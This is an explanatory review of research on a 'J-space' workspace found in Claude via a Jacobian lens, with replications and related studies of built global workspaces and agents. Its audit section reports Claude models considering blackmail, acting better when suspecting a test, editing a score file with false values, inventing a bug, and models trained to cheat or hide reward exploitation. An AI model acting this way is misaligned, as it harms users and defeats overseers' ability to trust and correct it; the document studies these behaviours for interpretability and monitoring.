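Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of what Claude represents about a concept. They built a representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it. They then split each representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one task, Claude silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap succeeded if the replacement was among Claude's five most likely answers. In two-step questions like the one about the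 spider, a swap succeeded only if Claude's most likely answer was the correct one for the replacement.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only about 6–7% of the representation's variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. In the most informative control (the last row), the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space. The remainder's small effect then mostly disappeared, so most of that effect had come through the J-space.

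A workspace should also make the same content available for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for facts about France and swapped "France" for "China" in the same way each time. Anthropic reports that Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. The average result was weaker. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures involved concepts that had barely appeared in the lens before the swap.

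The J-space also has little effect on some tasks. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Results were similar across eight passages.

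"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, including the ones the swap did not affect. A word in the lens therefore shows that Claude represents a concept, but not that Claude is using it for the task.

In another test, the length of a line entered the J-space only when the researchers asked Claude for it. A model has to track the length of a line to know where to break it, but while Claude continued a passage with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers had no effect on the breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

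### What ablation destroyed and spared

To see what Claude could do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word Claude was about to say, so that the ablation would disrupt its reasoning rather than just stop it from giving the answer.

Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or grammar, or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. Ablation also damaged the recall of trivia, which a person might not expect.

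Claude's maths held up much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space. This fits the evidence that models have to write out long chains of reasoning but not short ones, so the lens could be useful for the short steps that a chain of thought omits.

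Ablating only the early part of the J-space had a more specific effect. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Dehaene and Naccache report that without the early representation of France, Claude could still name France when asked to, but when asked for a different country, it named France about five times as often. They compare the early J-space's role to that of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold back automatic responses.

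The ablations show that Claude depends on its J-space for certain tasks, but not that the J-space makes Claude more capable than a comparable model that had learned to solve those tasks another way. Nobody knows how to train such a model, because the J-space arises from ordinary training and engineers can't simply leave it out.

### How much the J-space holds

At a typical token, about 25 J-lens vectors are active in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. Each vector corresponds to a word, but several words can belong to the same idea. For example, after Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, its J-space contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

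Gurnee and colleagues measured how many ideas the workspace can hold by giving Claude lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the middle layers together held only about six of the words Claude had read at any point, and any single layer held one or two. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after Claude had read only the first few, so Claude was evidently representing the category rather than remembering each word. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared almost at once.

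Claude could keep two simple concepts in mind at the same time, but had trouble doing so during a multi-step sum. This looks like a capacity limit, though Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out in their commentary that the lens may miss other concepts Claude is representing, because it can identify only those that have a single token in the vocabulary.

The network also seems to spread J-space content more widely than other content. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are especially good at copying J-lens vectors. When the researchers silenced the top 1% of these heads, Claude's success rate at identifying a concept injected into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Silencing the same number of random heads did not lower the success rate. Silencing the top heads changed Claude's next-word prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2%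 for the random heads.

### What the lens showed in audits

The lens lets people check for thoughts that a model doesn't write down. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But before it had written anything, its J-space contained "leverage" and "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". The last two words suggest that it recognised the scenario as staged.

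Gurnee and colleagues then removed 28 vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which Claude described the situation as a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and it now attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on suspecting a test. Nanda offers a less interesting explanation for part of the effect. Removing these vectors makes Claude less likely to write words like "test", and not having written that it is being tested may itself change how it acts. He still expects some real effect, because Claude had never attempted blackmail before the vectors were removed, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

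Another case comes from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. The model had to improve a system's performance score, but edited the score file instead. "Realistic" appeared in the lens as the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. In a separate session, the model failed to find a bug and invented one. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, then "fake" before its text contained any hint of deception.

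Anthropic also tested the lens on models that it had trained to have bad goals. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked it for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, its J-space contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a normal model's contained no such words. Another had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. It had also learned to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. An older method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix directly to the middle layers, showed neither word.

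Nanda was very impressed by the second result, because finding that hidden goal had earlier taken teams of researchers a lot of work. He was less impressed by the first, since he suspects such broad misalignment is easy to detect. He also warns that training a model to have an artificial goal may make it think about that goal constantly, so a goal that arose in normal training could be harder to find.

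Nanda expects the lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, and he predicts many false alarms. The limits that Gurnee and colleagues admit support this view:

- The lens names only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect.
- It gives a list of concepts without the relations between them. "Blackmail" could mean that Claude is planning it, expecting it or ruling it out.
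- Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and nearly all are unreadable in the first third of the network.
- A model could carry out a well-practised kind of misbehaviour automatically, without using the J-space.

Supervisors should also be careful about telling an agent what not to think about. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told Claude to concentrate on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

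### Training what Claude would say if asked

If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They let Haiku begin 10,000 tasks and stopped each one partway through.
2. They added a question that asked Haiku to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do next.
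3. To produce a good answer, they gave Haiku twenty principles from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task.
4. They deleted the principles and trained Haiku to give that answer without them. The training covered only the reflection and none of Haiku's actions in the task.

The researchers tested Haiku on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. In the first, Haiku had to report on an agent's work in 27 transcripts where the agent had faked a software bug. The second gave Haiku 100 roles with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Another language model scored Haiku's dishonesty from 0 to 1. The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after the training.

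| Benchmark | Original | After training | After training, with vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first benchmark, removing the vectors undid nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. On the second, it undid about half, but it also made the original model worse, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of that change was unrelated to the training.

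This is better evidence of control than the built workspaces have produced, because the researchers planned how they would change a model's behaviour and then checked that the change had happened that way. The benchmarks don't show whether the change would survive further training, as a lasting correction would need to. Nanda likes the method but thinks other theories of how language models work could also have inspired it, so its success is weak evidence about the J-space in particular.

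The method could also make audits harder. Once developers train a model so that "honest" and "integrity" appear in its J-space, those words are a weaker sign of what it will do. Penalising suspicious reasoning in a chain of thought has taught a model to hide its intentions, and it is worth testing whether training the J-space can have a similar effect.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

In their commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that Claude has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use flexibly. A stronger claim is that these form a privileged stream, whose contents affect one another and enter the stream and take effect through shared mechanisms. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace, with specialised modules that all receive its contents.

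They find strong evidence for the set. For the stream, they see promising signs in the capacity limit, the way one step of reasoning shapes the next, and the attention heads that copy J-space content. But their examples show how the evidence could mislead. Claude might use some representations for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms that hardly interact. The lens would detect both, because both make certain words more likely, and researchers would mistake two separate spaces for one.

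The same argument applies to broadcast. The lens selects directions that have a large effect on later words, so their large effects within the network are unsurprising. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) supports this concern by showing that the averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts. Gurnee and colleagues also measured broadcast on features found by a different method, but they sorted those features by how well they matched the lens, so this check is not fully independent.

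The mathematics also helps Anthropic's case in one respect. According to the same analysis, a direction that the lens selects could account for any share of a model's activity. The J-space's small share of Claude's activity is therefore a finding about Claude rather than a consequence of the method. The method also doesn't guarantee that words Claude might say will be intermediate steps in its reasoning.

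Gurnee and colleagues agree that they have not found separate modules. Without them, it is hard to say what global broadcast would mean, since there is no list of recipients to check. For someone supervising an agent, whether Claude has one stream or several unrelated sets matters more than the missing modules. Reading a single stream would reveal most of Claude's deliberate reasoning, but a tool that finds one of several sets could miss the others.

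### Ignition and recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but in their first draft they objected that nobody had shown ignition in the J-space, meaning that a content enters either fully or not at all. They asked for a test with stimuli of graded strength.

Gurnee and colleagues responded by giving Claude an artificial mixture of two country names in sentences such as one about where someone's sister would like to travel. They varied the mixture gradually from one country to the other. Claude's activations changed just as gradually in the early layers. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to hold meaningful content, the activations settled close to one country or the other and switched sharply between the two.

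Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of all-or-none behaviour, though they still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The same sharp switch occurs in Claude's activations as a whole, and only somewhat sooner in the J-space. Other researchers who weren't looking for a workspace have found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. The result may therefore reflect how those layers treat all ambiguous input, rather than a special process for entering the J-space.

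Recurrence is a bigger difference. The brain keeps a thought active by sending signals around loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth can partly take the place of time. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the lens at successively deeper layers. But the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many silent steps Claude can take before it has to write something down. The written text then becomes input for the next pass, which creates a loop outside the network.

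### Whether the claim could be wrong

The philosopher Tim Bayne has objected that global workspace theory has no formal definition, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has claimed that Anthropic's measure is unfalsifiable. But the individual experiments could have failed, and many trials did. For example, if replacing "spider" with "ant" had left the answer at 8, that would have counted against the idea that Claude reasons with the J-space.

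The objection has more force against the overall interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an imperfect view of Claude's true workspace. Failed swaps of number words could therefore mean either that Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace or that the lens missed part of it. They also propose that a task could count as automatic for a language model if it doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, nobody could find an automatic task that depends on the J-space. To make the claim easier to test, researchers would have to say in advance which tasks need the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

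Bayne's point helps explain why the commentators draw different conclusions from the same data. Dehaene and Naccache put most weight on what the J-space does, so they see a workspace with some differences from the brain's. Butlin and colleagues compare it with a list of architectural conditions, some of which it does not meet.

### Results on other models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, before Anthropic published its paper. Nanda concludes that the core claims hold up, though the individual results are uneven:

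| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Swaps change what the model reports | Weak but positive |
| The layers form distinct bands | Partly, with less clear boundaries |
| The model can hold a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in tasks across languages | Replicated |
| Intermediate concepts in two-step questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
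| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step result matters most, because the equivalent test on Claude is the main evidence that the J-space carries intermediate steps. In Qwen, swapping "France" may have changed the answer only because the model represents France and Paris in similar ways. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy to show whether this happened, and that errors in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures with rhymes and arithmetic. He still finds Anthropic's evidence on Claude persuasive because Anthropic controlled for timing.

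The team also newly found that Qwen's single tokens for some Chinese phrases, such as one that means "what does it mean", appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous. When the researchers suppressed these tokens, Qwen tended to miss the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praised eggs as a breakfast instead. Nanda calls this preliminary because suppressing the tokens may simply have damaged the model.

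*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) later tested the lens on 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector halfway through the network made that word the top choice for at least 92% of the 300 words tested. The remaining model, Qwen3-8B, reached only 52% at that depth but nearly 99% deeper in the network. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions that make models output particular words, but such a direction need not be part of a workspace.

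Other researchers are trying to improve the method. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the lens combines short-range effects with the effects of a few influential tokens, and proposes discarding the weaker connections as noise. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses concepts that take more than one token to name. Better tools would make the stronger claims easier to test, particularly that the J-space is one connected stream.

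The lens also takes little enough computing power to build that other groups can use it. Anthropic averaged across 1,000 texts but found in its own tests that ten work almost as well. Nanda's team built a lens for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four texts and eight graphics processors.

### Why training might produce a workspace

Anthropic suggests that a workspace is a general solution that intelligent systems find for certain kinds of problems, and Dehaene and Naccache propose something similar. If they are right, engineers might not need to build one, because a large enough model would develop one during training.

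Nanda gives a plausible account of how this could happen. When a model reads the name Michael Jordan, it looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which will be needed. Many later parts of the network may use "basketball", and many other names could also trigger it. It is efficient for all of them to represent the concept the same way, just as the parts of a program share a standard way to exchange data. The direction that makes the model say "basketball" is a natural choice for this shared representation, because training already pushes many parts of the network towards it.

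The J-space's timing is consistent with this, since it is already present after Claude's initial training on predicting text, before Anthropic trains the model to act as an assistant. The later training changes what the J-space contains. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the finished model's J-space contained "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still processing the message. At the same point in the message, the J-space of the model without assistant training contained "pain" and "feels".

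However, this account explains why a network would use a shared format better than it explains why the channel would be narrow. Many parts of a network could benefit from representing "basketball" in the same way even if the network had room for thousands of concepts at once. The models tested so far are also all language models, which makes them too similar to establish a general law. Anthropic suspects that Claude's workspace consists almost entirely of words because producing words is the only thing Claude can do. Designers also gave transformers a shared memory, the residual stream, which every layer can read and write, so training only had to produce a common way for the layers to use it.

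## Testing whether a built-in workspace does the work

The J-space came out of ordinary training, so nobody can list the parts of Claude that read from it. A workspace that engineers build should be easier to judge, because they know where it is and which modules connect to it. But a trained network can leave it almost unused, or use it differently than intended, and still answer every question correctly. Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu found examples of both in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* They also built a small language model whose modules do combine broadcast information with their own. They tell these cases apart by transplanting a message from one input to another, choosing the inputs so that each possible use of the message produces a different answer. Yin Jun Phua's *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (December 2025) relied mainly on ablation, and its results are harder to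 interpret.

### What accuracy and ablation leave open

Suppose a network has two modules, a source that stores who holds each object and a receiver that stores where each person is and gives the answer. Someone asks where the football is. The source could broadcast the holder's name, "Jeff", and the receiver could look up Jeff's location in its own memory and answer "room". He and Wu call this recombination. It fits global workspace theory, in which each specialist uses the broadcast in its own way. But if the source also has access to people's locations, it could work out the whole answer and broadcast "room", which the receiver would only have to repeat. He and Wu call this relay.

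Both networks answer correctly, and both fail if an engineer cuts the channel, so accuracy and ablation tests can't distinguish them. The difference matters for correcting a network, because changing the receiver's record of where Jeff is will change the answer only if the network recombines information rather than relaying it.

An ordinary transplant also doesn't distinguish a relay from a network that recombines. Suppose Bill is in the hospital in both inputs, and the only difference is that Bill holds the football in the second. If an engineer copies the source's message from the second input into the first, both networks will answer "hospital". The relay will do so because the message contains that finished answer, and the network that recombines will do so because its own memory places Bill there.

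He and Wu solved this problem by moving Bill as well. They run the network on one input, the recipient, where Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. The message comes from a second input, the donor, where Bill has the football in the kitchen. After the transplant, there are three possible answers:

| What the receiver does with the donor's message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
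| Relays the donor's finished answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

"Hospital" is the wrong answer to both inputs, so the network can produce it reliably only by combining the donor's holder with the recipient's locations.

To check the method, He and Wu trained four small networks whose design determined which module had to compute the answer. Two of the networks could only relay information, and two could only recombine it. The transplant identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

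### How AFGW answers a question

The main model, AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), has 6.9 million parameters. Each input uses sentences such as "Jeff is in the room" to describe a world of four objects, four people and four places. Some questions, such as where Jeff is, need only one fact, while composition questions, such as where the football is, need two.

AFGW has four modules. One reads only the records of who holds what, and another reads only the records of where people are. The other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. To produce each token of an answer, the model goes through four rounds, each with three steps:

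1. Each reader forms a query from the question, its private state and the current broadcast, and uses it to search its own memory.
2. Every module updates its private state and writes a packet of 640 numbers. A reader's packet describes what it found.
3. The packets compete with one another and with an empty option. The workspace then broadcasts their weighted sum to every module:

   *b*ʳ⁺¹ = Σₑ *π*ₑʳ *p*ₑʳ

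Here *p*ₑʳ is the packet that module *e* writes in round *r*, *π*ₑʳ is its weight, and *b*ʳ⁺¹ is the broadcast that all the modules receive in the next round. The weights, including the empty option's, add up to 1. When He and Wu measured the weights in four versions of AFGW trained on less data, the source's weight averaged between 0.96 and 0.995 in the third round, so the broadcast was almost entirely the source's packet.

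In the football example, the first reader finds Jeff and the broadcast carries that result to the second reader, which can then search for Jeff's location. The second reader answers from its final private state and its last search. The modules can communicate only through the workspace, and the output has no direct connection to it.

The designers chose which memory each module reads and which module answers each type of question. AFGW had to learn everything else from errors in its final answers, including what to put in the packets and how to use them.

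### Four tests of the broadcast

He and Wu trained four copies of AFGW and ordered their tests so that each test addresses a question the previous one left unanswered.

He and Wu tested whether the models need the broadcast by setting every broadcast to zero. Accuracy on composition questions, which was 98% with the workspace on, fell by 69 to 78 percentage points. Accuracy on one-fact questions, which was 99%, fell by at most 2.3 points. Some loss on composition questions was inevitable because the receiver lacked one of the two facts. But the models got only 21–27% of these questions right, while the best possible guesser with only the receiver's memory would have got 46–53%. Training had made the models depend on the broadcast more than the design required.

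To test whether the receiver computes with the content, He and Wu replaced only the packet that the source writes in the third round, the last round that can affect the answer. The receiver then gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. It gave the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases and kept the original answer in 0.7%. Replacing a packet with itself changed nothing, and neither did transplanting the fourth-round packet, which no module reads.

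The broadcast works by changing which record the receiver looks up in its memory, rather than by influencing the receiver's private state directly. He and Wu first left the transplanted packet in place but gave the receiver the query it would have used without the transplant. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they instead kept the original broadcast and installed the query that the transplant had produced, the receiver gave the transplant's output in 2,047 cases. The query also specifies a particular person. When He and Wu installed a query from an input where a third person, Cara, held the football, the receiver gave the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the intervention.

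To test whether one message can serve several modules, He and Wu trained two copies of a variant with one source and three receivers, whose memories covered people's locations, colours and access rights. A single transplanted packet made all three receivers give their own recombined answers in 84% of 1,024 episodes, compared with 3% without it. The untouched models got all three answers right in only 85% of episodes, so there was little room to do better. This is much closer to broadcast in Baars's sense than the Toulouse group's robot, where a single policy read the workspace.

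The packets may also be fairly easy to inspect. Part of each reader's packet is a weighted sum of the representations of words the reader has just read. Transplanting only that part produced the recombined answer in 1,741 of 2,048 cases, compared with 41 for the rest of the packet. A supervisor might therefore be able to read "Bill" from the broadcast, although He and Wu didn't test this. The supervisor would still need to check the receiver's memory to predict the answer "hospital".

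### A workspace model that ignored its broadcast

He and Wu also trained two copies of a different workspace model on short stories in which people move around and pick things up. Like AFGW, this model had four modules, four rounds, competition and a broadcast to every module. Unlike AFGW, it had one module that could read all the records, and its output could read the workspace directly. Both copies answered every held-out question correctly, 8,192 in total. Half of these questions required two facts.

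Neither copy used the content of its broadcast. He and Wu tested 2,048 outputs, and none changed when they set the broadcast to zero or when they replaced it with a donor's broadcast in all four rounds. When they zeroed everything the modules received from the workspace, including a separate slot for the goal, the models still answered 2,017 of the 2,048 questions correctly. The one reader could find who held the object, keep that result in its private state, and then look up where that person was.

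When He and Wu zeroed the workspace for both the modules and the output, the models lost 514 answers, a quarter of the total. When they zeroed it only where the output read it, the models still lost 405, so most of the loss came from the direct connection to the output. An engineer who ran only the first test could reasonably have got the wrong impression that the broadcast was coordinating the modules.

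The model has the parts on checklists of workspace properties, including specialised modules, competition for a limited workspace and a broadcast to all modules. But people who monitored its broadcast would learn nothing about how it reached its answers. AFGW avoids this problem by splitting the facts between two modules and removing the direct path to the output. Most language agents have neither restriction. MIRROR's Talker, for example, can often answer from the conversation without using the summary.

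### Relay and recombination in the same network

Even a network that depends on its broadcast may not use it as intended. He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture, starting point and order of examples. In both, the source could read the receiver's records as well as its own. In one model's training data, they scrambled the receiver's copy of the records that contained the answer, so only the source could work out the answer. The control model trained on intact records. At test time, both models had accurate records.

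| Result out of 512 questions | Scrambled records in training | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the workspace on | 512 | 510 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after an ordinary transplant | 512 | 512 |
| Relayed answer after the three-answer transplant | 512 | 0 |
| Recombined answer after the three-answer transplant | 0 | 512 |

The three-answer transplant shows that one model had learned to relay information and the other to recombine it. An engineer who saw only the first three rows would think that the two models work the same way.

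He and Wu confirmed this by changing the records at test time. When they changed the receiver's memory, the control's answer followed the change in all 1,171 cases where it should have made a difference, while the relay model's answer never did. The relay model's answer followed changes to the source's copy instead, in 1,168 cases. Fixing a mistake in the receiver's memory would therefore correct the control but have no effect on the relay model.

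Four models trained with scrambled records in a quarter of the composition examples relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases, even though the receiver's memory had been reliable for most of their training. But when He and Wu let one module read both memories and left the training data intact, eight models still recombined in 97% of cases. Small differences in the data can change the outcome, so engineers who want modules to keep their separate jobs need to check the trained network.

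### Backup routes and the value of competition

Ablation can also make a workspace look unimportant when the network uses it but can manage without it. He and Wu added a second connection between the two readers and trained two models with the workspace switched off for half of the examples. After training, zeroing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 out of 512 in one model and 6 in the other. But both models were using the workspace, since a transplant moved 76 and 134 outputs to the recombined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

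The method of ablation also mattered. When He and Wu replaced the broadcast with one from an unrelated input, rather than with zeros, the same models lost 96 and 84 answers. They had learned to work with an empty workspace but not with a misleading one. A supervisor who wants to disable part of an agent would need to know which kind of failure its training had covered.

Other variants cast doubt on how much the workspace's special features contribute. He and Wu trained four models with fixed, equal weights for all the packets, so the packets did not compete. These models answered 2,001 of 2,048 composition questions correctly, almost the same as the 2,006 with learned competition. Transplanting all three of the source's usable packets produced the recombined answer equally often in both designs. Competition did concentrate the useful content in one packet, which might make the broadcast easier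 to read.

Modules that sent messages directly to one another, with no shared workspace, also recombined what they received, as did a version of Goyal and colleagues' slots. The study was designed to find out how a network uses a message, and it has no matched comparison to show whether a workspace makes the network more capable.

### From AFGW to a pretrained model

He and Wu tested whether the method works outside networks built for it, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen first answered a question about ownership with a name. In a later message, He and Wu gave it a table of names and locker codes and asked for the code that belonged to the name in its previous answer. They replaced Qwen's internal representation of the name with one recorded on another input with a different owner and table.

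Qwen gave the recombined answer, the code for the donor's name in the recipient's table, in 71 of 128 cases with the transplant and 12 without it. It gave the code from the donor's own table in 11 cases with the transplant and 5 without it. Attention played the role of AFGW's memory queries. In 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant had changed, restoring the original attention pattern undid the transplant's effect, and installing the altered pattern reproduced it. Random changes of the same size passed both checks in 2 cases.

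The success rate of 55% is well below AFGW's 97%, partly because Qwen had other ways to reach the answer. When later tokens could no longer read the name's representation, the number of correct answers fell from 100 to 69, so Qwen could often answer correctly without it. He and Wu also chose a task in which they already knew which token carried the information and where the model would use it. Their result shows that the test can work in a pretrained model, but they did not find a global workspace in Qwen.

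AFGW's task is much simpler than the tasks people would give an agent. The model answers questions about fixed facts and doesn't act or plan. It answered 973 of 1,024 composition questions correctly in worlds twice as large as those in its training, but the sentences and types of question were the same. It also resets its workspace and private states after every token, so the experiments can't show whether a correction to the workspace would last.

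The test is precise because its world is simple. Since He and Wu know every fact in it, they can calculate the exact answer for ignoring, relaying or recombining a message. It is much harder to say in advance what a shopping agent should do with one customer's goals and another's memories.

Finding a workspace in a large model is a separate problem. Bayne's complaint about the missing formal definition applies here, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* adds that the theory doesn't precisely define broadcasting either. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) proposes measuring how strongly the rest of a network can drive a candidate part, how strongly that part can affect the rest, and how well the two connect. These measurements could help researchers find a part to test, and a transplant could then show what the network does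 with the content.

Researchers can apply similar tests to written reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) has a model write out two to six fact-lookup steps, then transplants the activations for one altered fact and checks whether the final answer changes to the one that fact implies.

### Phua's agents built on rival theories

Phua used ablation to compare mechanisms from several theories of consciousness in small agents that move around a grid. Two baseline agents had no workspace, and only one had a memory. A third agent had a workspace of four slots. A fourth added a self-model, inspired by higher-order theories, which summarised the agent's internal state and estimated whether its next answer would be right. Phua trained them all to imitate a program with perfect information about the task. The main results come from 20 training runs of each agent.

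In the first experiment, an agent saw one of two cues through noise, reported which it was and sometimes had to bet on its answer. Removing the self-model hardly affected accuracy, which went from 88.5% to 88.2%, but the agent's confidence no longer tracked whether it was right. A correct answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 92% of the time with the self-model and 50% of the time without it, which is no better than chance. Phua compares this to blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage can respond correctly to things they say they can't see.

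The agent's wiring made this result almost inevitable, because the part that reported confidence received information only from the self-model, while the part that chose actions bypassed it. Phua had also trained the confidence score directly on whether the agent's answers were correct. The experiment shows that an engineer can build separate systems for acting and for judging confidence, but not that good judgement requires a self-model. In a more informative test, Phua kept the self-model and removed the workspace. The confidence estimates also fell to chance, so the self-model needed the workspace's content to make useful estimates.

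The second experiment tested the workspace itself. An agent saw two cues, moved around an empty room and then had to report each cue at a different time. With all four workspace slots, it reported both correctly in 99.5% of episodes. That fell to 28.1% with two slots and to zero with none.

Here too, the design guaranteed part of the result. Phua sent the cues only to the workspace, so removing it also cut off the agent's access to the cues. The baseline agents failed because they never received the cues, so they are not matched baselines. Phua also removed slots after training, so the drop with two slots doesn't show how well an agent trained with two would do. The slots filled in order, with no competition for entry, so the experiment tests whether an agent needs its memory but not whether selecting what enters is useful.

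Phua saw something like ignition in a related measurement. A simple classifier could recover the cue from the agent's internal state about equally well with one, two, three or four slots, but not with zero. The result comes from only five training runs, and we would expect an agent with nowhere to store a cue to lose it. Phua therefore describes the change as a contrast between having a workspace and having none, and doesn't claim a precise threshold. The paper also gives two figures for the standardised difference in performance between four slots and two, 9.70 in the results and 1.65 in the discussion, so the raw percentages are easier to rely on.

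The third experiment covered robustness and a measure inspired by integrated information theory. In people, a magnetic pulse to the brain tends to produce a more complex response when they are conscious than when they are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Phua disturbed the agents' internal states and measured how hard the resulting activity was to compress. If the measure tracked how tightly an agent's parts were connected, the workspace agent should have scored highest. It scored 0.33, while the two baselines scored 0.78 and 0.84. Phua suggests that a shared channel makes activity more repetitive and so easier to compress. The result is a useful warning against applying a brain measure to machines, but it doesn't test integrated information theory, because Phua did not calculate the quantity the theory defines.

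Phua then added noise to the workspace slots. The plain workspace agent's accuracy fell from 100% to 75% when the noise was about 4% as large as the normal signal. Training this agent on noisy examples did not help. The agent with a self-model stayed above 80% when the noise was half as large as the signal. Phua concludes that a workspace spreads information and needs a self-model for quality control.

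The paper's own control weakens this conclusion. The fourth agent remained robust when Phua switched off the self-model and let the agent choose actions directly from the workspace, so the self-model can't have been filtering out the noise then. The agent's extra training may instead have changed what it stored in the slots. Phua could test this by giving the plain workspace agent the same extra training signal without a self-model and repeating the noise test. The protection was also less consistent than the main result suggests. In a smaller follow-up with five training runs, two of the agents with a self-model fell to 75% accuracy at noise of about 17%.

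## Is conscious-style coordination what limits general intelligence?

He and Wu's tests show that a network can learn to reason through a broadcast, but not that a machine needs one to become more capable. The case for building a workspace starts from the idea that neural networks already do the fast, parallel, unconscious part of thinking well but lack the slow part that flexibly coordinates the rest. There is good evidence that working in steps helps both people and machines, but much less that the steps have to pass through a narrow shared channel or that engineers have to design one.

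### The serial part of a task

A trained network can recognise a face or a spoken word in a fraction of a second, which is the kind of work Baars assigned to unconscious specialists. Planning a trip is different because the hotel depends on the flight and the flight depends on the dates. Bengio and others have linked the global workspace to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking people use for such problems. If networks have too little System 2 thinking, adding more specialists should bring smaller and smaller gains.

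Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s, illustrates the point. Suppose that a tenth of a task consists of steps that each need the result of the last, and that a machine can split the rest evenly among *N* processors. If the machine also does the serial steps *k* times as fast as before, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.1/*k* + 0.9/*N*).

| Parallel processors | Serial steps at original speed | Serial steps twice as fast |
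|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 16.9 |
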